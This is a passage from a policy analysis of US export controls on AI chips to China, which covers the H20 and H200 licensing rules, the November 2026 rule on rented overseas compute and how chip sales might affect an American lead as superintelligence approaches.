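Mathematics moved much faster. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, to 94%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, which he worked on with the company's Claude model. A proof needs no factory, customer or regulator, and it is finished once somebody has checked it. Very little other work is like this, so rapid progress in mathematics is better evidence of how fast AI can produce ideas than of how fast it can change an economy.

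### A sudden military capability

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is a better example of fast change with practical consequences. In April 2026, its ability to break into software alarmed the US government. Mallaby writes in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* that the administration had wanted to leave AI companies alone but suddenly decided that the model could undermine the financial system. He says officials took control of who could use it, later let Anthropic release it more widely, and then told the company to withdraw it.

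Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also says that a model like this could "bring down modern capitalism" if anyone could use it. Nobody has tested that claim, but the government's reaction doesn't depend on whether it is right. Mythos mattered to national security before any bank or army had reorganised itself around it, because it existed on one company's computers.

In the same interview, he dismisses as the "singularity delusion" the idea that the first country to reach superintelligence wins. He says companies, governments and armed forces will argue about liability, data and supervision before they deploy a model, and they need data centres and electricity to run it. These views are compatible if he is talking about different uses. Putting AI into every branch of an army takes years of training and procurement, while a small team can attack a computer network with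 one model.

Slow adoption can make such attacks worse, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, while defenders have to update every system that has it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes this point about the whole economy, arguing that if every task is essential, improving one achieves little, but breaking one can be very damaging. The weak links that delay the benefits of AI could therefore speed up the harm, for example if somebody used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

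Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, goes further than Kokotajlo, who warned against relying on growth figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his main expectation that growth will stay at an ordinary 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

### Which fields could change first

A field can change quickly if a small organisation can do the work on computers, test the result cheaply and use it without anyone else's cooperation.

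| Field | What could change within months | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The methods and models of a leading company | Large training runs, more chips |
| Cyber operations | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Choosing targets, getting political approval, repairing systems |
| Weapons research | Designs, simulations, analysis of tests | Physical tests, production, training troops |
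| Medicine | Ideas for drugs and experiments | Animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing |
| The wider economy | Some online services | Robots, factories, regulation, habits |

AI research would change first because an AI company needs no outside approval to use a new model to help develop the next one. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is the best evidence of fast change in any field. Cyber operations would follow soon after.

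There is much less evidence that superintelligence would speed up weapons research. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei warned in January that a country of geniuses could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Common Dreams quotes Meta's AI chief as expecting much faster research on weapons. Neither article gives an example of a weapon that AI has already produced sooner. Weapon designs could still improve quickly, and some weapons need little more than a design and a small laboratory. Others, such as submarines, would still take time to build because they need a shipyard.

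Slow adoption doesn't by itself make chip exports safe. A buyer can benefit from using chips for AI research or cyber operations as soon as they are running in a few data centres, whereas economic growth requires many more chips over many more years, and the buyer may be making its own by then. Restricting sales for two or three years could therefore greatly affect the balance of power, which is the national-security case for controls, while hardly affecting China's long-run prosperity.

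## Which AI chips has the United States let China buy, and on what grounds?

As of December 2026, American companies may sell chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China with a US government license, but not their newer flagship chips. The government has tightened and loosened the limit several times since 2022, and its official reasons have changed along with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, writes most of the rules. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance, or TPP:

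$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, roughly that of the H100 and the H200.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | No, since October 2022 |
| H800 | 16,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
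| H200 | 16,000 | Since January 2026, with a licence |
| Blackwell and Rubin | Over 21,000 for the main models | No |

### The first controls and the belief in scaling

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. BIS later said the controls were meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

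AI chips are general-purpose processors, so the military case for restricting them depends on scaling, the belief that models become more capable when trained with more compute. If this is right, a country short of chips will have worse models for every purpose, including war. The design of the 2022 rule fits this belief. It covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, which developers need to use thousands of chips in one training run. BIS issued the rule eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the government was acting on a belief in scaling before most people had seen what scaling could do. By January 2025, BIS openly described large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced models.

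Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the H800, which was legal to sell because its connections were slower. BIS stopped those sales in October 2023. It replaced the connection speed test with a test of "performance density", or processing power relative to the chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries, BIS also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries. It extended them to companies headquartered in China as well, wherever they operated.

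BIS said it was closing loopholes. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) judged that the agency's main concern by then was keeping the United States ahead in AI, after ChatGPT and similar models had shown over the previous year how powerful the technology was.

### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing requirement. It put countries into tiers. Companies in 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while many other countries faced limits on how many they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

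The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the aim was to stop countries of concern from using chips abroad to train advanced AI, while still letting them use chips for ordinary work such as banking and telecommunications. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the government also wanted to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

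Days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and, as Kharon reported, said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". These objections concerned how the rule treated friendly countries, and the direct controls on China stayed in place.

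But dropping the rule still helped China. Chinese companies could already rent computing power abroad, because BIS had long held that renting out a chip's computing power was not an export. The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips reached the countries where they rented. Without that limit, Reuters reports, data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, and Chinese companies used them to train and run AI models. Chinese companies could therefore legally use Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, even though they could not legally buy them.

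### Banning the H20 and allowing it again

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. An H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, depending on the type of calculation, but the H20 has a lot of fast memory, which matters greatly for running trained models. Rules based on processing power therefore understated the H20's usefulness.

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, along with sales of a comparable AMD chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. In August the White House agreed to let both companies sell the chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

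John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected to the July decision and proposed a different way to set the limit. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes his argument that officials should compare an export chip with the best one China can mass-produce, rather than with America's best. Under his proposal, the limit would stay just ahead of Chinese production and rise with it, so American companies could compete for Chinese customers without selling them chips much better than those they could get at home.

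Sales of the H20 soon stopped anyway. Senator Mike Rounds said after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2025 that the company was not selling chips in China. Huang said Chinese buyers would not accept weakened chips, and that Nvidia should offer them the most competitive ones it could. He also met President Trump that day. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

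### The terms for the H200

BIS issued the rule that carried out Trump's decision on 13 January 2026, and it took effect on publication two days later. It replaced a "presumption of denial", under which officials normally refused a licence, with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth was what made the H20 so useful. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the main Blackwell and Rubin chips don't.

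A seller also has to meet several conditions, which BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* set out:

- **Supply:** The exports must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
- **Volume:** The total TPP exported must not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
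- **Users:** The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer must have procedures to stop such users from gaining remote access.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance and security.

The cap on how much a company may send to China rises with its American sales. The easier review applies only to exports to China and Macau. BIS (2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries, so Alibaba has a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Singapore.

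The government's share of the sales rose from 15% to 25%, and it collects the money through a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on chips within the same performance limits. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, so they incur the tariff on their way to China. The government may collect its share this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

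BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The official text also cites the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The Biden administration had cited almost the same aim to justify keeping such chips out of China, so the two administrations disagreed mainly about whether sales help or hurt it.

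They also compared the H200 with different chips. It is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, so by that comparison selling it to China looks like a modest concession. But it is several times as fast as the H20, which Moolenaar had already argued was much better than anything Chinese companies could make.

### Licensed, sold and delivered

An American licence allows a sale, but the sale may not happen, and a chip that Nvidia has sold may not have reached a data centre in China. Press reports often mix up these stages, although the number of chips at each is very different.

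| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Licensed | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Delivered | None by May, "very few" by July | 2026 |
| Sold | $2.4 billion of Nvidia's Hopper products, the family that includes the H200 | Quarter ending 25 October 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Reported in November 2026 |

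The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures in November. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the total, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) also lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with about 150,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, and the ride-hailing company Didi with about 100,000. The committee's records marked these orders as "not shipped".

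If the companies had delivered all the licensed chips, China would have gained at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. But the Chinese government also has to approve the imports, and it has mostly not done so. In January 2026, officials told some technology companies that they would allow H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to press reports cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Officials had earlier asked companies to pause orders while the government considered making them buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. The Indian Express reports that regulators later withheld approval for large-scale imports because China wants to depend less on American technology.

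This is probably why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong, although the reported 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Deliveries before the quarter began were tiny, so earlier sales can't explain the difference. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or the reported number is too high.

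On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason. The US government had not withdrawn its permission, and the January rule still allows the sales, so Nvidia could apply to resume them.

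### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS released a rule on overseas renting, which had grown since May 2025 and, by one estimate, supplied about a quarter of China's AI computing power. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise it.

The official announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips, but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The government says the policy is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. Neither this announcement nor the January one about the H200 justifies the policy with a forecast of how soon AI will reach any particular level.

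A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for a small research group but less than 0.05 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

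Data centres that share work across a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several sites. A Chinese company could still rent a smaller number of chips from each of several unconnected data centres and run finished models on them, but it would struggle to combine the chips for a large training run. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier may also need a licence if the data centre's customer isn't Chinese but is training AI models for a Chinese company.

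Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people, is exempt if the company files a report. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content or contain AI models that can, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent chips in Malaysia, build advanced AI models as well as running shops and video apps, so US officials will have to find out which of these the rented chips are used for.

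Export rules normally apply to future shipments, but this one also affects chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then must stop the service or risk penalties. BIS will decide case by case, and operators of Southeast Asian data centres with Chinese customers expect licences to be hard to get, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

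A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States or owned by a US parent are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licences. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government decided not to enforce it.

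The restriction on renting may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also backed a bill that would let it regulate such services, which suggests it thought it lacked the authority. The announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

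### What Congress may add

On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that the company had knowingly diverted them or broken export law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia and the Justice Department are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, smuggled any, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it did. The week before the hearing, the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which in effect blocks it from receiving more chips.

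The hearing left the rules unchanged, but two bipartisan bills would change them. One, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and require companies to report diverted chips. Nvidia already offers customers optional software that can show which country a chip is in, but it opposes making this compulsory. Reuters reports that Congress may include the bill in the annual defence act, which it expects to pass in December.

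## Why would the approach of superintelligence be a reason not to sell chips to China?

If superintelligence is only a few years away, the chips China buys now will help determine how far behind its AI labs are when it arrives. The American Conservative made this argument in November 2025, just after President Trump said he would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China. It argued that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four to seven months, so within a year the chips then running chatbots would be running "armies of autonomous AI engineers and scientists". That forecast was somewhat early, but the idea has spread. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, put recursive self-improvement at the center of the debate over chip controls.

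The argument has five premises:

1. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and the shortage holds them back.
2. More chips would give them better models and let them run more AI workers.
3. Once AI does much of the research, a lead in AI grows.
4. A country that is ahead at the decisive time gains lasting power.
5. Chips sold now will still be running then.

There is good evidence that China is short of chips and that chips last for years. The claims about a growing lead and lasting power are mostly predictions about AI that nobody has built yet.

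### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026, Anthropic published *2028*, one of the fullest versions of the argument. It predicted that transformative AI, roughly the "country of geniuses" that Amodei had described, would arrive by 2028. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's, and thought the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon. In its first scenario, they secure that lead, and China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

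Anthropic recommends that governments stop chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and leaks of chipmaking equipment. It also recommends that they punish distillation (training one model on another's outputs), make clear that companies doing this without permission are breaking the law, and promote American AI abroad. The November 2026 rule on rented chips has since carried out part of the first recommendation.

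All of this would be good for Anthropic's business. It competes with cheap Chinese models, needs scarce chips, and loses money when rivals copy its models. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it wants to sell chips to China. So it makes sense to check both companies' claims against estimates from people who sell neither chips nor models.

### How short of chips China is

Anthropic's figures for Chinese production are well supported. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The same percentages appear in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, assumptions the think tank considers very generous. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output doubles, because Nvidia's grows faster.

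Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and only about 1% through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That memory is hard to make. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun producing a type that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

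Chinese companies fill much of the gap with foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that chips rented abroad supply 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%, Mint reports. The rented chips are especially useful for training because they are in large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models.

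Early signs suggest that losing access to American chips slows Chinese developers. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu's next model is already late, and a source told Reuters that the new rule could push it into 2027. These sources are anonymous, and a company with a late model has a reason to blame American rules. But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

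DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may provide a better test because the company has been training it on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 is close to the best American models, the shortage of Nvidia chips will look less serious, at least for a company with first-rate engineers and enough Huawei hardware.

### How much lead a chip advantage buys

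Chinese laboratories have done well with the chips they have. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet its best models are only about 6.5 months ahead, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Other estimates of the compute gap are smaller, partly because they count different things. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's total capacity and a lead of six to nine months. Anthropic cites a study that estimates an advantage of about 11 times if the United States tightens its controls.

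Distillation may explain why the lead is so short. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports the institute's finding that a 16-fold advantage would normally give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover about half of it through distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage would be worth about 3.25 months. If that holds for larger and smaller advantages too, then

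$$\text{lead in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{US compute}}{\text{Chinese compute}}\right)$$

| American advantage in compute | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 7x | 9 months | 4.6 months |
| 11x | 11 months | 5.6 months |
| 16x | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 170x | 24 months | 12 months |

This is a rough guide, since it extrapolates a long way from a single estimate. Still, it suggests that chip controls alone wouldn't produce the lead Anthropic wants. If distillation continues as it does now, even a 12-month lead would require an advantage of about 170 times. If distillation stopped completely, the present advantage would be enough for a 12-month lead, but far too small for a 24-month lead unless something else widened the gap.

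Chips also run trained models, and twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies. The extra copies bring in more revenue while AI mainly answers customers' questions, but once AI can do research, they can do the work of extra researchers. The same chip therefore becomes more valuable to a rival as superintelligence gets closer. Even a lab that has distilled or stolen a model needs chips to run it on a large scale, as ChinaTalk points out.

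### Why a lead might grow

Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments. As AI takes over the research, the better model also helps build its successor, which widens the lead further.

Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, six months behind. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, the United States would make as much progress in those six months as it would in five years at today's pace. China would still be only six months behind, but its models would be far weaker than America's at any given moment.

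The American lead, measured in months, could also grow if a shortage of chips kept Chinese research from speeding up. Suppose American research ran at twice the ordinary pace for a year while Chinese research stayed at the ordinary pace. The United States would make two years of ordinary progress and China one, so the lead would grow from six months of ordinary progress to 18. That would put it in the middle of Anthropic's range, even if the number of chips each country owns didn't change.

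The evidence for this is mixed. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled at Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured little or no speed-up at their own companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support tighter controls but say it is unclear how much automated research will accelerate AI capabilities. A lead could even shrink if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, because the leader would slow down first and the follower would catch up.

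The premise that today's lead will matter more depends on the same unsettled question as the shortest timelines, which is whether AI will soon speed up its own development. People who expect superintelligence in 2027 because they think AI will do so should also expect the lead to matter more, but those who expect it for another reason, such as ever larger training runs, have less cause to.

### Would the power last?

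Anthropic's argument that a lead in AI brings power is strongest for cyber operations. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure before anyone else had such a tool. Anthropic also expects armies to put new AI capabilities into use within weeks rather than years. That is plausible for software, but much less so for anything that requires new weapons or training.

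The American rules do little to keep civilian chips from helping the Chinese military. The January rule forbids military users, but IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that nobody can realistically control who ends up using the chips or what for. A model that a shopping company trains on licensed chips could still help plan a cyberattack.

None of this proves that the power would last. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives anyone a decisive, let alone permanent, advantage. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) takes the middle view that breakthroughs will spread quickly to America's rivals, but that Washington has a short time to turn each one into a lasting advantage. It therefore calls a lead at the frontier "essential but insufficient".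 Even Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

For the power to last, the leader would have to use its lead to do something the follower couldn't later undo. It might, for example, permanently disable the follower's AI programme or develop defences that made the follower's weapons useless. Superintelligence might make such things possible, but there is little evidence either way.

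A more modest reason to want a lead is that it would give democracies more time to make AI safe. Amodei has argued that they can safely slow their own AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer. That is a real weakness, because if any increase in the lead is worth having, the argument rules out every sale, however small its effect, and gives no way to weigh that effect against the disadvantages of blocking the sale.

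### How much the licensed chips would add

The effect of selling chips to China depends on how much computing power it already has, and published figures conflict. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article, cites an Institute for Progress forecast that China will have 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and add about 1.3 million in 2027. ServerNews reports that the institute's October study puts the total much higher, at 4.6 million now and 8.8 million in 2027, counting Chinese-made, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips.

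The larger totals are more likely to include all of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million at that point, which is more than the German article's 1.7 million for a year later. The article doesn't explain what its figure covers, but it may be a narrower category.

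The United States had licensed about 880,000 chips by May. Suppose that Nvidia and AMD delivered all of them and each was equal to one H100. If $S$ is the computing power China would have without them, in millions of H100-equivalents, their share of the new total is

$$\frac{0.88}{S + 0.88}$$

| Estimate of China's compute | Without the licensed chips | Licensed chips' share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, end of 2026 | 1.7 million | 34% |
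| Smaller, end of 2027 | 3.0 million | 23% |
| Larger, late 2026 | 4.6 million | 16% |
| Larger, 2027 | 8.8 million | 9% |

The licensed chips would therefore equal about eight months of China's expected growth in 2027 on the smaller estimate, or two and a half months on the larger. By the rough formula above, they would cut the American lead by about two months or by less than one, before allowing for distillation. This assumes Chinese companies would use them as they use their existing chips. If they reserved the new chips for training their best models, the effect would be bigger.

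These shares are best treated as an upper bound, because China has in effect blocked the imports and most of the chips have not arrived. Companies that received H200s might also have rented or smuggled fewer other chips, which would have made the net gain smaller than 880,000. AMD's chips may be up to about 30% more powerful than an H100, which would raise the shares, but this matters much less than the missing deliveries. Hindustan Times notes that China might gradually let in the chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, which would bring the actual shares closer to the upper bound.

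Restricting rented chips may matter more than refusing these licences. ChinaTalk's model estimates that for every 10% of China's rented computing power that the November rule stops, China's frontier compute falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. That delay is in when China gets a given amount of compute, and the delay to its AI models would probably be shorter. The largest potential sale was to ByteDance and Alibaba, which had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned their applications without acting on them.

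### One chip fewer for someone else

When factories are already making as many chips as they can, each chip sold to China also means one fewer for customers elsewhere.

Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) works this out for the H200. Nvidia's newer B200 uses the same stacks of high-bandwidth memory, six for each H200 and eight for each B200. If memory makers can't produce any more stacks, making 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, so the loss is

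$$0.75 \times 2.3 \approx 1.7$$

units of computing power for every unit that China gains. The American lead in compute would shrink from both directions. Not all the delayed B200s would have gone to American companies, but most probably would have, since about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

This calculation applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and the institute found only weak evidence that American customers would have bought them at current prices. Sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in a single quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. If all 880,000 licensed chips were H200s and Nvidia had sold its stock first, it would have needed to make only 180,000 more, and other buyers would have lost about 300,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.5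 million if every chip had been new.

Making H200s for China takes up production capacity that could be used for American buyers' chips, which is a strong objection to making more of them but a weak objection to selling those already in stock. By early March, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for Chinese customers. It then moved production capacity to its newer Rubin chips for American buyers, which is good evidence that the two compete for capacity. This competition should ease as factories expand, but the new memory plants that SK Hynix and Micron are building will not reach mass production until 2027 at the earliest.

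The November rule may have the opposite effect. Mint reports that Southeast Asian data centres that lose Chinese customers are looking for American ones, and may have to cut prices to attract them. American companies could then use chips that would otherwise have trained Chinese models, without waiting for new ones.

### Why a later date weakens the case

AI chips stay useful for years. The Institute for Progress found that earlier generations remained in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. At that rate, the H200, released in late 2024, would be used for frontier training until late 2028, although that may end sooner because it shares the design of the H100, which came out in 2022. Companies keep running models on old chips well after that. Nvidia said in February that even its six-year-old chips were sold out in the cloud, and the typical price of renting an H200 rose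 from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. An H200 installed in early 2027 would probably still be doing useful work in 2030.

But the licensed chips would make up a much smaller part of China's compute. If China's compute kept growing at the rate in the larger estimate, about 1.9 times a year, their share would fall from 16% now to 5% at the end of 2028 and just over 1% at the end of 2030. On the smaller estimate, it would fall from 34% to 14% and then 5%. Enforcing the November rule would slow the growth of China's compute, so these shares would fall more slowly.

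Chinese production is likely to improve too. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that Chinese chipmakers might start to catch up with demand in 2027, after four years of work on alternatives to American tools. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. This is probably the chip that the Institute for Progress had expected to match the H200 at the end of 2027 at the earliest.

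Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030, while Huawei's chips remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. A Huawei chip made in 2030 would then be comparable to an Nvidia chip from 2026 or 2027, and better than an H200. China could still have far less computing power than the United States, but the decision to sell H200s depends on how much the sale would help China, and a few hundred thousand old ones would no longer help much.

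The argument weakens more slowly in two cases. The first is if sales continue. The 880,000 chips are a single batch, but a government that allowed sales of better chips every year would let China keep replacing its aging ones. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 can accept sales now and still want to stop them around 2031, if they trust a future government to do so.

The other case is if a shortage now does permanent damage. Hindustan Times reports that Moonshot, Zhipu and other smaller Chinese laboratories don't make a profit and need to keep releasing models to raise money. A year without enough chips could put some out of business or lead their best engineers to leave. China's large technology companies would survive, so the damage would be limited, but it could last longer than the chips would have.

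If superintelligence were only months away, most chips sold now would arrive too late to matter much. The case against selling is therefore strongest for someone who expects superintelligence in roughly one to four years, a period that includes the dates given by Anthropic and the AI Futures Project.

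## Which arguments for selling chips hold even if superintelligence is near?

Most of the commercial arguments for selling chips to China hold only if superintelligence is far off, because the benefits take years to arrive. Other arguments hold even if it is near, and some get stronger. Some people think export controls act too slowly to matter, or that China can copy American models. Others think controls make a reckless race or a war more likely, or that superintelligence would be just as dangerous in American hands. But several of these arguments show only that chip controls aren't enough, not that the United States should sell.

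### If progress had stopped

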